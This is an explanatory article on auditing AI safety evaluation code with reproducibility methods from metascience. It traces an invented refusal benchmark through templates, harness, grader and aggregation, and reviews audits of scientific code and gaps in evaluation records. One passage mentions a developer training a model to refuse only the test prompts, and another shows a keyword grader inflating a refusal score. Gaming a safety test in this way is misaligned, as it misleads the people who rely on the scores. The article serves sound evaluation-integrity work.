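# Auditing AI evaluation code with the reproducibility methods of scientific software

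## What reproducibility means and what evaluation code does

Metascience, or meta-research, is the empirical study of how people do research. Ioannidis (2018), in *Meta-research*, says it covers the methods, reporting, reproducibility, evaluation and incentives of science. The UK Metascience Unit's *A year in metascience (2025)* (2025) takes the same idea from the funder's side, using the scientific method to improve the policies and processes of science.

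Many scientific results now depend on code that the researchers wrote themselves, mostly without formal training in software development. A minor mistake in that code can produce a serious error in a reported result, and a reader who has only the article cannot find the mistake. Metascientists have therefore tested whether others can obtain the code, run it and reproduce the published numbers. The US National Academies' report *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) traces the practice to the early 1990s and to Jon Claerbout, who wanted researchers to share data and code openly.

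AI safety testing produces its numbers in much the same way. When a developer reports that its model refuses 94% of harmful requests, that figure comes from a list of prompts, a program that sends them to the model, and a rule for what counts as a refusal. Anyone who wants to rely on the figure has reason to examine all three.

### Reproducibility, replication and robustness

The National Academies define reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same input data, code, methods and conditions of analysis. The committee treats "computational reproducibility" as a synonym, and the longer term is less likely to be misread. Replication means asking the same scientific question again with newly collected data. The Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) adds robustness, which is tested by asking the same question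 of the same data with other justifiable analyses. There are usually many such analyses. Ioannidis points out that 20 yes-or-no choices in an analysis give 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, ways to analyse one dataset.

Suppose a developer writes 100 prompts, each asking for help with something harmful, sends each one to its model once, and publishes that the model refused 94 of them. An outsider who runs the developer's code on the same prompts and also gets 94 has reproduced the result. A second outsider, who writes 100 new prompts of the same kind or rebuilds the test from its description, is attempting a replication. A third does a robustness check by keeping the model's original replies but counting half-answers as failures to refuse, where the developer had counted them as refusals.

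A 2018 review by Lorena Barba, which the National Academies summarise, found that some fields don't distinguish between reproducibility and replicability, while others define the two terms in opposite ways. In 2016 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society that publishes computing research, began attaching badges to articles, and it used "replicated" to mean that another team had got the result with the authors' own materials. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped its definitions of the two terms to match the rest of science. A "Results Replicated" badge from before mid-May 2020 therefore means that another team reused the authors' code, while the same badge from after that date means that another team rebuilt the work independently. An auditor who finds either term in an older computing paper has to check which meaning applies.

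The distinction matters because a result can pass one check and fail another. In *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues (2026) reproduced more than 85% of published claims, while 72% of the statistically significant estimates held up in robustness checks.

### One test item on its way through the code

Evaluation code is all the software that turns a model and a set of tasks into a reported score. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and a harness is the software that sends the tasks to a model, collects the outputs and runs the scoring. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 57 harnesses in *Towards Evaluation Engineering* and stress that the benchmark and the harness can fail separately. A fragile harness can spoil a sound scoring rule, but a harness can also carry out a bad rule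 reliably.

Prompt 37 of the invented refusal test asks for a text message that would trick a pensioner into giving up a bank password. It begins as a task, which Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines as a single test with defined inputs and success criteria. The auditor needs the exact wording of all 100 prompts and a version number for the set. Checking the scoring also requires a written statement of what counts as a refusal.

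The model seldom receives the prompt alone, because a template usually adds other text, such as a system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads first) or a line about the format of the answer. If the template includes an instruction to decline dangerous requests, the 94% was measured with that instruction, and a customer who uses the model without it may see a different result. The template file doesn't show the full text, because the code fills it in at run time, so the auditor should ask for everything that was sent to the model for prompt 37.

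The next component is the harness, which loops through the prompts, retries failed calls, cuts off replies that run too long and saves the results. In the refusal test it does little else, because each prompt gets only one reply. Tests of agents also need a scaffold, which consists of the prompts, tools and control loop that let a model act over many steps. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues that a score on such tests should be attributed to the model and software together. On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in one standardised scaffold and 55.4% in Anthropic's own Claude Code. An auditor therefore needs the configuration file and the exact versions of the harness and any scaffold used in the run, since the code now in the repository may be months newer.

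The harness then has to connect to the model, either through a provider's programming interface or on the tester's own machines. The model's name alone is not enough to identify what was tested. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from a group of governments for third-party evaluators, warns that the same underlying model can have materially different capabilities depending on the provider, for example because one provider stores the model's numbers at lower precision. Outputs can also vary even when the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, is zero. The guide asks evaluators to record the model version, the provider, the commit hash (an identifier for the exact state of the code), the prompt templates, and the inference and scoring settings. It excludes refusal tests from its scope because they are a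 form of safeguard testing, but the list suits them well. The list also includes whether safeguards were on, which matters a great deal for prompt 37 because the test measures a separate filter instead of the model if that filter blocks the request first.

Evaluation code runs in an execution environment, which includes the operating system, the hardware and the version of every software library. The National Academies list this environment, along with data and methods, as one of three things that researchers should report. For an evaluation with 100 short prompts, a list of library versions may be enough. For an agent that writes and runs programs, the environment also includes the files, the network access and the time limit, any of which can determine whether the agent succeeds. A container image, which packages software with the libraries it depends on, would save an auditor much of the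 work of reconstructing the environment, but only 12 of the 57 harnesses that Zhao and colleagues examined come with one.

The reply to prompt 37 now goes to the grader, which marks an output as passed or failed. A grader may be a text match, a suite of software tests, a person, or another language model used as a judge. Anthropic describes code-based graders as cheap and reproducible but brittle when a valid answer takes an unexpected form. It describes model judges as flexible but non-deterministic, so they need calibration against people. Suppose the developer chose a text match that marks a reply as a refusal if it contains "I'm sorry", "I can't" or "I cannot". The auditor needs the grader's code, its verdict on each of the 100 replies, and the replies themselves. For a model judge, the auditor also needs the judge's version, instructions and logs.

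Aggregation turns 100 verdicts into one number, which depends on the rule used to combine them. With four calls timed out and 90 of the other 96 replies marked as refusals, the score would be 94% if the code counted a time-out as a refusal, 93.75% if it dropped the time-outs, and 90% if it counted them as failures to refuse. Repeated trials can make the choice of rule matter more. If the model refuses a given prompt nine times in ten and the harness sends it three times, the chance of at least one refusal is 1 − 0.1³, or 99.9%, and the chance of three refusals is 0.9³, or 72.9%. The lower figure is the better measure of safety, since a person who wants the scam message can ask again. To work out which rule the developer used, an auditor needs the item-by-item results and the script that combined them. Zhao and colleagues found that only 13 of the 57 harnesses could attach any estimate of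 uncertainty to a score.

The last step is the published figure, which appears in a paper or in a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safety findings. Before publishing it, the developer may have run the test a dozen times to fix bugs, try out templates, and produce the final result. The International Network advises evaluators to tag each log with its purpose so that a reader can tell a debugging run from a final one. The auditor needs to know which run produced the published 94%. Otherwise, a rerun that returns 91% could mean either that the code has an error or that the auditor has the wrong settings.

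### Who writes the code and what depends on it

AI developers write evaluation code for their own use first. Anthropic recommends running automated tests on every change to an agent and before launch, as a first line of defence. Developers then publish some of the scores. Reuel, Hardy and colleagues note in *BetterBench* that developers widely use benchmarks to report performance and compare models on release. Several of the largest developers have also adopted safety frameworks under which test results help to decide whether a model can be released and with which safeguards, so an error in a grader can change what reaches the public.

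Academic groups build many of the benchmarks and publish results on them, chiefly to compare models or to study some behaviour. Their influence comes from other researchers reusing the benchmarks. Reuel and colleagues use a definition in which a dataset and a metric become a benchmark when a community of researchers adopts them as a shared way of comparing methods. Researchers who reuse the dataset tend to use its scoring code too.

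Independent evaluators include government institutes, nonprofit organisations and companies. Their results are third-party, meaning they come from someone other than the model's developer. The developer's own results are first-party. Governments and customers use third-party results to check what developers report. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, a trade-press report, policymakers and regulators are putting more weight on independent tests before deployment. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility along with internal and external validity. However, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which the US standards agency NIST issued with a draft guide in January 2026, says that consistent practices for validity, transparency and reproducibility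 are "only beginning to emerge".

Code also moves between these groups. In *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, Abbas, Waggoner and Olive describe eight months of maintaining inspect_evals, a public collection of more than 70 community-contributed evaluations. A volunteer can write a version of a university's test for such a collection, and a company or institute can then use that version in a report. The organization named on the report may therefore not have written the grader.

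### Three questions for an audit

An audit of evaluation code has to establish whether the code runs, whether it returns the reported number, and whether that number is right. It helps to keep these answers separate.

A failure on the first question provides almost no evidence about the score. A library may have changed since publication, or the provider may have withdrawn the model, and the 94% could still be a good measurement of what the model did at the time.

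Computational reproducibility answers the question about the reported number, and an auditor can check it in two ways in an AI evaluation. The auditor can run the developer's saved replies through the grader and the aggregation script again. If the grader uses a text match, this should give exactly 94. Or the auditor can send the 100 prompts to the model again, which produces new replies and perhaps a 92 or a 95. For scientific computing in general, the National Academies accept agreement within a justified range where identical output is not a reasonable demand, and they ask researchers to share the intermediate output of any non-deterministic step. In an AI evaluation, that output is the saved replies. If the developer discards them, the auditor can do only the second, noisier check.

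In the last question, "right" means only that the number accurately gives what it is supposed to measure, here the share of these 100 prompts that the model refused under the written definition. A score can be right in this sense and still be of little use to a regulator, because the 100 invented prompts may not resemble what real users ask.

Suppose the model answers prompt 37 with "I'm sorry your last message didn't work" and then supplies a more convincing scam text. The grader finds "I'm sorry" and records a refusal. Suppose also that 12 of the 94 recorded refusals are of this kind, and that 2 of the 6 recorded failures are real refusals in words that the list lacks, such as "I won't help with that". In that case, the model refused 94 − 12 + 2 = 84 prompts and gave harmful help 16 times, while the published figure implies 6.

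Rerunning the grader on those replies will return 94 on any machine for as long as the software works, so the result is perfectly reproducible, but it is ten points too high. Generating fresh replies would not expose the fault, because a model that habitually apologises will do so again. Testing 100 new prompts would not expose it either if the auditor scored the replies with the old grader. Adding "I won't" to the list of phrases catches the two missed refusals but makes the score less accurate, raising it to 96. To find the fault, somebody has to read the replies, or grade them by a separate method, and compare the verdicts with the grader's one by one.

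Errors of this sort occur in practice. Anthropic mentions a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". It is harder to say how common they are. Zhao and colleagues sorted 16,560 problem reports from their harnesses by cause and attributed 8.3% to code that runs but gives incorrect results. Among reports about the scoring stage, the share was 25.9%. The real share could well be higher, because the reports include only errors that somebody noticed, and a faulty score is easier to miss than a crash since it may look like a slightly better or worse model.

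Reproduction can still help find such errors, because someone else examines the materials. The National Academies acknowledge that rerunning mistaken code gives consistent but incorrect results, but they also cite an economist whose attempt to reproduce earlier results revealed errors in a statistics program that many others in the field were using.

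## How audits of scientific code are done and what they found

Metascientists usually audit code by collecting a set of published papers, trying to reproduce each one, and reporting the share that succeeded. In the audits described here, that share ranges from a few percent to more than 85%, and it depends heavily on which papers the auditors started with and what they counted as a success.

### The standard design

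Most audits share a basic design. Krähmer, Schächtele and Auspurg (2026) describe each step of their audit in *Code sharing and reproducibility in survey-based social research*. They audited articles that use the European Social Survey, which interviews people in about 25 countries. Anyone can download the survey data, so the researchers who used it could not cite privacy as a reason to withhold their code.

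Auditors first draw a sample, ideally without selecting for faults. Krähmer and colleagues took articles published between 2015 and 2020 from the survey's bibliography and kept one per corresponding author. After they removed those that were out of scope, 1,123 articles remained.

In July 2022 the team emailed the authors to ask for all the code used to get from the raw data to the published results, and sent up to three reminders. They ended up with code for 396 articles, or 35%. 439 authors never replied, and 92 were unreachable. Of the 196 who replied without sharing anything, 62 had lost the code and 29 had never kept a permanent copy. The team varied the wording of its requests at random, but no version changed the sharing rate by more than 6.9 percentage points.

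An article can contain hundreds of numbers, so auditors have to decide which ones to reproduce. Krähmer and colleagues randomly selected 100 articles from those with suitable code in Stata, a statistics program. They counted every statement about findings in an abstract as a claim and looked for the numbers in the article that supported it. This gave them 272 claims and 699 results. The work was harder than they expected because some abstracts made claims that no number in the article clearly supported.

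Auditors who run the code need rules for how much they may repair and how long they may spend. Krähmer and colleagues installed missing packages, corrected file paths and sometimes rearranged a script, but they left substantive errors in place and did not ask the authors for help. They often spent several hours on one article, whereas some other auditors set much stricter time limits. An auditor who stops after an hour will record some failures that could have been fixed with more time.

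Auditors also need a rule for what counts as a match. Krähmer and colleagues counted a result as exactly reproduced if the coefficient (the estimated size of an effect) was identical to the published one. They also reported how many results came within 10%. Other auditors allow different margins, or require only that the effect has the same direction and is still statistically significant. It is best to choose the rule before anyone sees the outputs, since a rule chosen later can be picked to suit the result.

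The last step is to classify the failures. In this audit, 162 results produced no output. For 42, the authors had run their analysis on a cleaned version of the survey data but supplied neither that version nor the code that made it. For 32, the code did not contain the relevant analysis. Another 25 depended on outside data that the team could not obtain, 45 had several problems at once, and 18 failed for other reasons. Most of these failures came from gaps in what the authors kept or sent, and few had much to do with computing skill.

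### Audits that compare the numbers

Of the 699 results that Krähmer and colleagues tested, 355 (51%) came out exactly as published and 182 (26%) came out different. For the other 23%, the attempt failed and produced no output. Most of the differences were small, and the direction of the effect matched in 174 of the 182 cases. The team compared effect sizes for 118 of the differing results. The published effect was larger in 53 and smaller in 65, so the errors do not seem to have biased the published results towards stronger findings.

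A broader audit was part of SCORE, a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA funded to assess the credibility of social and behavioural research. For *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) drew a stratified random sample of 600 papers published in 62 journals from 2009 to 2018. Authors made data available for 144 of the papers (24%), and the team found source data for another 38. Analysts then assessed 143 papers.

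The team called a claim precisely reproduced if every statistic matched the original, and approximately reproduced if every statistic came within 15% of the original, or within 0.05 for a p-value (the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect). Some papers had many claims, so the team weighted the claims to make each paper count once. Analysts reproduced 53.6% of the papers precisely and 73.5% at least approximately.

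The reproduction rate depended strongly on what the original authors had shared. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that analysts with both data and code reproduced 91% of papers at least approximately and 77% precisely. When they had to rebuild the dataset from public sources such as census files, the rates fell to 38% and 11%. For papers with data but no code, the rates were 73% and 43% in the accepted manuscript by Miske and colleagues, whose figures differ slightly from the published ones. Code probably helps because a methods section cannot record every choice about which cases to drop or how to recode a variable, so an analyst without the code has to guess.

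Brodeur and colleagues reported the highest rate, reproducing more than 85% of claims. The 110 articles they audited, 79 in economics and 31 in political science, appeared in 2022 and 2023 in 12 journals that require authors to publish data and code. Small teams of researchers mostly chose their own article, some from shortlists prepared for one-day events called replication games. Teams spent an average of 13 working days, though this varied widely. Reproductions failed because the materials were incomplete, the code did not run, or it gave inconsistent results. The teams also found coding errors in about a quarter of the studies.

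Overall, 72% of significant estimates held up in the teams' robustness checks, but the rate varied widely with the kind of change. Estimates held up 78% of the time when a team changed the measure of the supposed cause, but only 45% of the time when it changed the measure of the outcome, though the 45% comes from only 96 reanalyses. In an AI evaluation, the nearest equivalent to the outcome measure is the grader.

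SCORE included a separate robustness study, in which at least five analysts independently reanalysed each of 100 papers. The analysts' choices changed the exact result more often than the conclusion. The Center for Open Science reports that 34% of the reanalyses gave the original result within a narrow margin, while 74% reached the same conclusion.

### Audits that only run the code

Comparing the code's outputs with the results in an article takes a person time, so some researchers automate the audit and check only whether the code runs to the end.

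*Computational Reproducibility of R Code Supplements on OSF* (Saju, Holtdirk and colleagues, 2025) started with 296 projects on the Open Science Framework, a public repository, that contained code in R, a programming language for statistics. The relevant files had disappeared from 32 projects, and 261 of the remaining 264 had no file listing the software that the code needed. The team wrote a program that reads each script, infers which packages it depends on, builds a container with those packages, and runs the script inside it. The program built containers for 249 projects and ran 460 scripts, of which 119 (26%) finished without an error. Only 40 projects had every script finish.

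Missing packages caused 26% of the failures. Another 19% came from files or folders that were not at the path given in the script, often because that path was on the author's own computer. A further 18% came from variables or functions that the script used but never defined or loaded.

Researchers have run similar audits of Jupyter notebooks, documents that combine code, text and output. Saju and colleagues report that 24% of notebooks ran without errors in a fully automated test by Pimentel and colleagues (2019), and 11.6% did in one by Samuel and Mietchen (2024). Samuel and Mietchen collected 27,271 notebooks associated with biomedical publications. They were able to install all the declared software for 10,388 Python notebooks, and 1,203 of those ran without an error.

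A script can finish running and still print a different number from the one in the paper. So the share of these scripts and notebooks that would reproduce a published result without help is at most the share that ran, and probably lower.

### Why the rates differ so much

The table shows what each rate measures. The last column counts everything in the original sample, including papers and scripts that the auditors could not test.

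| Audit | Original sample | What counted as success | Rate among those tested | Rate in the whole sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brodeur and colleagues | 110 articles in journals that require sharing | Published results reproduced, after minor fixes | 85% | 85% |
| Miske and colleagues | 600 papers in 62 journals | Statistics within 15%, or 0.05 for p-values | 73.5% | 17.5% |
| Krähmer and colleagues | 1,123 articles using one survey | All main results within 10% | 53% | 19% |
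| Saju and colleagues | 558 R scripts | Script finished without an error | 26% | 21% |
| Samuel and Mietchen | 27,271 notebooks | Notebook ran without an error | 11.6% | 4.4% |

The choice of denominator makes the largest difference for Miske and colleagues, whose rate drops from 73.5% to 17.5% when papers without usable data count as failures. Krähmer and colleagues reviewed earlier audits and found a similar gap, with a median success rate of 56% among papers with all the necessary materials and 15% among all papers. Outside social science, the rate among all papers can also be low. *Assessing data availability and research reproducibility in hydrology and water resources* estimates that between 0.6% and 6.8% of 1,989 articles that six journals published in 2017 are reproducible.

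In the audit by Krähmer and colleagues, the reproduction rate depends on how strictly success is defined. In 63 of the 100 articles they tested, more than half of the main results came within 10% of the published value. The rate falls from 63% to 53% if all the main results have to come within 10%, and to 45% if they all have to be identical. Of the 53 articles that passed the 10% test on every result, 14 started from data that the authors had already cleaned, so nobody could check the cleaning. Counting those 14 as failures lowers the 53% rate to 39%.

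Those rates all leave out the articles without code. Only 35% of authors shared any, so including the rest turns 63% into 22%, 53% into 19%, and 39% into 14%. An auditor who made no repairs would report a rate close to zero, because almost every set of files needed some. The same articles can therefore yield a rate of 63% or 14%, and both would be accurate if the auditor stated the rule used.

The right denominator depends on what the reader wants to know. Miske and colleagues suggest using the low figure for how many results an outsider can verify, and say the high figure may be closer to how often papers report their results accurately. But the high figure still involves a guess about the 457 papers that nobody tested. The true share could be anywhere from 17.5%, if none of them would reproduce, to about 94%, if all of them would. A similar problem would arise if an AI developer published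 the code for only its simplest tests. An audit of that code could find a high reproduction rate and provide no information about the other tests.

Success rates also depend on whether someone repairs the code. Brodeur and colleagues did not count a wrong file path or a missing package as a failure, because their teams fixed it. In the automated audit by Saju and colleagues, those two problems stopped about 154 of the 341 scripts that failed. If someone had fixed them all and no script had then hit another error, the success rate would have risen from 26% to about 59%. This estimate is generous because each script stopped at its first error, which may have hidden others, and some of the files were missing altogether. Still, faults that a competent person can repair in minutes could account for a large part of the gap between automated and manual audits.

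Help from the original authors can raise the rate further. Willems's *Insights from the SwissRN Computational Reproducibility Hackathon 2025* describes a Swiss event in 2025 where 19 participants at least partly reproduced four of five papers, with some of the authors present to answer questions. Five papers are too few to give a meaningful rate. The authors had also submitted their own work, so they probably had more confidence in their code than most.

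Auditors who choose journals with strict sharing rules can expect higher rates too. Brodeur and colleagues call their sample highly selective and say it may give an optimistic upper bound. Nearly all the articles they sampled came with cleaned data and analysis code, but only about 30% also included the raw data and cleaning code. Auditors can also lower the rate by picking papers they expect to fail, though only 3.6% of teams in this study said they had chosen a paper because they doubted its main results.

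### How reliable the auditors are

A failed reproduction can be the auditor's fault. To measure how often this happens, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2025), in *The reliability of replications*, asked 85 independent teams to reproduce the results of one study of immigration and policy preferences. They randomly assigned each team to receive either the study and its code or only a description of the methods and results.

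Teams with the code got the same direction of effect and the same statistical significance for 95.7% of results, compared with 89.3% for teams without it. The gap was larger for matching the published figures to the second decimal place, which teams with the code did 76.9% of the time and teams without it did 48.1% of the time. The researchers examined how the teams had worked and found both mistakes and differences in procedure. Even after they corrected for the mistakes, only the group with the code reliably reproduced the results.

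All the teams with the code had the same materials, so any differences in their results came from the teams or their software. An auditor who works alone and insists on identical numbers will therefore report some failures that are not the original authors' fault. The 76.9% comes from a single study and is not a general error rate for auditors, but it is low enough that a second person should repeat any failed reproduction before the auditor reports it.

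Some auditors have partial safeguards against this. In SCORE, more than one team reproduced 62 of the claims, and Miske and colleagues counted whichever attempt came closest to the original. This protects authors from a careless analyst, but it also raises the overall reproduction rate. Krähmer and colleagues reviewed doubtful cases as a group when they matched claims to results.

Inexperienced auditors may fail to reproduce sound results, but they may also miss weak ones and so make a paper look better than it is. Brodeur and colleagues found that teams with more coding experience reported lower robustness, which they take as a sign that experienced people are better at spotting fragile results. They think the 72% robustness rate would probably have been lower if every team had been equally experienced.

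Some of the disagreement comes from software. In 23 cases, teams in the same project rewrote the analysis for a different statistics program. They found major differences in 3 cases and minor ones in 10. Another team ran the original code in a different version of the same program and got noticeably different estimates. Getting a new number after changing the software therefore does not by itself show that either number is wrong.

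### Sharing rules and checks before publication

Some journals now require authors to share data or code, and a smaller number run the code themselves before publishing. Papers in these journals do better in audits. Miske and colleagues compare papers by journal policy in their accepted manuscript.

| Journal policy | Papers with data available | Precisely reproduced, among those attempted |
|---|---|---|
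| None of these rules | 16.0% | 40.3% |
| Data sharing required | 87.5% | 70.5% |
| Data and code sharing required | 66.2% | 71.9% |
| Sharing required and results checked before publication | 100.0% | 65.0% |

The difference in data availability is large and statistically clear, but the researchers call the evidence on reproducibility only suggestive. The table gives no sign that checks before publication add anything to a sharing rule, but this is a weak test because only two of the 62 journals (3.2%) ran such checks in 2018.

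Brodeur and colleagues found that the share of papers with data and code attached in 12 journals rose from 59% in 2014 to nearly 90% in 2021–2023. During that period, some of the journals appointed a data editor to enforce the sharing policy and check that results reproduce. Much of the improvement at those journals came in the first year after the appointment, which makes it more likely that the editors had an effect. The figures cover only whether authors shared their files, so they don't show whether the files worked.

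These findings don't prove that the rules improve reproducibility. Strict journals may attract authors who already keep their code in good order, as Krähmer and colleagues point out. The rules are also concentrated in economics and political science, where 77.8% of the journals in the SCORE sample had at least one such rule in 2018, compared with 6.8% of the journals in other fields. Better reproducibility could therefore come from the training, tools or habits of economists and political scientists rather than from the rules.

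Two other findings suggest that the rules may increase sharing more than they improve the quality of what authors share. Newer papers in the SCORE sample were more likely to have data available, but among papers that analysts could attempt to reproduce, the newer ones were no more reproducible than the older ones. Krähmer and colleagues found that sharing ranged from 18% in business and management to 46% in political science, while reproducibility was around 50% across fields once they had the code. Both comparisons rest on small numbers of papers. Miske and colleagues suggest that a burdensome rule might even lower the success rate among shared papers, by adding files that nobody else can use.

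The experiment by Breznau and colleagues provides stronger causal evidence because they assigned access to the code at random. It shows that access made auditors more successful with that study. It does not show that a journal's rule would lead authors to write better code, but it gives an auditor a reason to ask for the original code even when the written description of a test looks complete.

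## Choosing the claims and getting the materials

A system card can be more than a hundred pages long and mixes test scores with descriptions of safeguards and judgements about risk. Before running any code, an auditor has to turn that text into a list of testable claims and work out which materials each test would need. Research papers need the same treatment, though they usually make fewer claims.

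### From a document to a list of claims

Suppose the developer in the invented refusal test writes in its system card, "The model refused 94% of harmful requests, more than its predecessor, and we consider its safeguards adequate for release." An auditor should split that sentence into three claims.

| Claim | Materials an auditor needs |
|---|---|
| The model refused 94% of the 100 prompts | Prompts, template, settings, model version, saved replies, grader, verdicts, aggregation script |
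| It refused more often than its predecessor | The same materials for the older model, and evidence that both models had the same prompts, settings and grader |
| Its safeguards are adequate for release | The refusal rate the developer required and why, evidence that the prompts resemble real misuse, the configuration customers receive, any other results behind the decision |

The score and the comparison are descriptive claims because they report what the models did. The statement about release is a normative claim because the developer asserts that the model is safe enough. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, offer a rule for telling the two apart in papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They count a claim as normative if a paper's authors use the abstract, conclusion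 or policy discussion to argue for a deployment decision, or to argue that a model is above or below a danger threshold or that a safeguard is adequate. The 94% is descriptive by itself but becomes evidence for a normative claim once the developer uses it to justify a release.

Different claims need very different materials. For a developer's claim that an outside team found no dangerous increase in what users could do with the model, Vishwarupe and colleagues would ask for the team's protocol, the scope of its test set, and the threshold for "dangerous" with the reasons for choosing it. For a claim that a training method cut toxic outputs by 80%, they would ask for the training configuration, the evaluation code, the original model, and the reward model that scored outputs during training. They report that developers almost never release the reward model or the evaluation code.

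Rerunning code can settle a descriptive claim but not a normative one. An auditor might confirm the 94% and still think that six scam messages in a hundred is too many. But if the audit finds that the true figure is 84%, the argument for release is weaker whatever threshold the reader prefers. So it makes sense to trace each normative claim to the scores it depends on, audit those scores, and list separately any premises that running code can't test.

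Normative claims also need splitting. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low. But METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. An auditor who had written down a single claim, such as "Anthropic has these risks under control", could not have recorded both judgments.

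Vishwarupe and colleagues want authors to do this work themselves by filling in a claim inventory. For each safety claim, they would give its scope, the materials needed to evaluate it, how they will disclose those materials, and any uncertainty that limited access introduces. The scope statement has to identify the system they tested, which might be a training checkpoint (a saved state of the model), a version with its refusals relaxed, or the product customers use. It also covers the test environment, the parts of the pipeline that were present, and known sources of error.

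An auditor can fill in the same form for a system card that came without one, and ask the developer about any blanks that remain. For the refusal test, the auditor would soon need to ask whether the developer tested the final model or a checkpoint from a few weeks earlier, and whether the separate safety filter was on.

Few auditors have time to check every number, so they should start with the scores behind a release decision, where errors matter most. But an auditor who checks only those scores can't say how reliable the rest of the document is. A reasonable compromise is to check all of them, add a random sample of the others, and report the two success rates separately. The auditor should choose the claims before learning which materials are available, since otherwise the sample will favor claims that are easy to check. Claims without a supporting number, like those that Krähmer and colleagues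 found in some abstracts, should stay on the list, marked as untestable.

### What the public record contains

An auditor will find few of these materials already published. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) measured how much is missing by combining a community repository of evaluation runs with benchmark descriptions and model catalogues. In June 2026 the collection held 101,955 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks.

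The team grouped these results into 50,461 entries, each combining one model, one benchmark and one metric. It then checked whether each entry included the basic settings needed for a rerun. For ordinary tests, these were the temperature and the token limit, which caps the length of a reply. For tests of agents, the team also looked for an evaluation plan and the limits placed on the run.

At least one basic setting was missing from 96.5% of entries. The token limit was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. Every entry for an agent benchmark lacked both the plan and the limits.

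Developers' own reports were the least complete. The collection had both a first-party and a third-party report for 180 combinations of model and benchmark. On average, the first-party reports had 0.0% of the basic fields filled in, and the third-party reports had 16.6%. The sample is small and both rates are low, but the comparison does not support the idea that developers document their tests better because they know them better.

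An auditor could rarely compare a result with a second report of it, because 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark had only one reporter. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the team's 5% threshold. For example, three organisations reported GPT-5 scores ranging from 84.7% to 98.9% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems.

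Some of these gaps may not be real disagreements. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, one organisation reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 and another reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the organisations may have tested different models. Reuel and colleagues also warn that their software can mistake one benchmark for another when the names are ambiguous. In addition, their threshold does not account for chance variation.

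Safety benchmarks did better on one measure, with the developer as the only reporter for 0.8% of their results, compared with 15.1% for agent benchmarks and 12.5% for general ones. However, the collection doesn't include every published result. It probably misses many of the private safety tests that developers describe only in system cards, whose results are the hardest for outsiders to check.

A reader of a record with a missing field can't repeat the test with the same settings, but the gap doesn't show that the score is wrong. The developer may have chosen sensible settings and recorded them internally, or published them in a footnote that nobody copied into the repository.

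A complete entry does not show that a score is right either, because the grader can be faulty even when the settings are recorded. Reuel and colleagues worry that developers will present complete documentation as proof of a good evaluation.

Temperature and token limit are also far from enough to rerun an evaluation. The basic fields leave out the random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices), the hardware, and any settings that make outputs repeatable. For the refusal test, an auditor would also want the system prompt, the exact model version and the grader. So at most 3.5% could be rerun faithfully from these entries alone, and the real share is probably much lower. The team's longer list of 28 fields includes scoring rules and known limitations, and the median benchmark had 10.7% of those fields filled in.

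The auditor then has to ask for the rest, and some requests succeed. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerned an Anthropic report from February 2026, METR had five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Most auditors will probably get less, judging by how few authors sent Krähmer and colleagues their code.

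It helps to record whether the materials in each request were published, shared in confidence, refused or lost. A developer may have a good reason to refuse, but one that has lost the replies behind a published score can no longer check that score itself. The denominator of any reported success rate should include all four outcomes.

### Why developers withhold tests

One reason to keep a test private is that models learn from text from the internet. If that text includes the test and its answers, a model can score well by recalling them, which is called contamination. A developer could also train its model to refuse only the 100 prompts in the refusal test. The score would rise to 100%, but the model would still help with slightly different scams.

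Some benchmark files contain a unique string of characters, called a canary, so that developers can find the files and remove them from training data. This works only if developers search for the string and people who copy the benchmark include the string.

Other tests contain dangerous material. To find out whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, experts write questions about the hard steps, and they often write the correct answers too. A test of hacking ability may include working attacks on real software. Publishing such a test could cause some of the harm it was meant to measure. Even ordinary safety repositories contain harmful text, although it is milder.

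Developers also treat code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) as trade secrets. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled at Stanford University, records many refusals to disclose information on these grounds. It scores a developer 0 or 1 on each of many questions about what it discloses. In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic gets 3 points on the first 18 questions, which concern training data. For 11 of the 15 zeros, Anthropic answered that the information is proprietary and withheld "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". The index measures openness rather than good conduct, so a developer can earn the point on how it treats data workers by admitting that it doesn't know.

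Contamination is harder to detect when developers keep their training data secret. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that the average score in the 2025 index was 40 out of 100, and that no major developer adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. If a developer withholds both the test and the training data, readers have to trust that it kept them apart.

### The case for publishing everything

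Publication allows people whom no developer would have thought to ask to find errors. The false refusal on prompt 37 is obvious to anyone who reads the reply, but only people with access to the reply can notice it. Having one chosen evaluator check the work is a weak substitute, because auditors also make mistakes, as Breznau and colleagues found, and nobody else could notice them.

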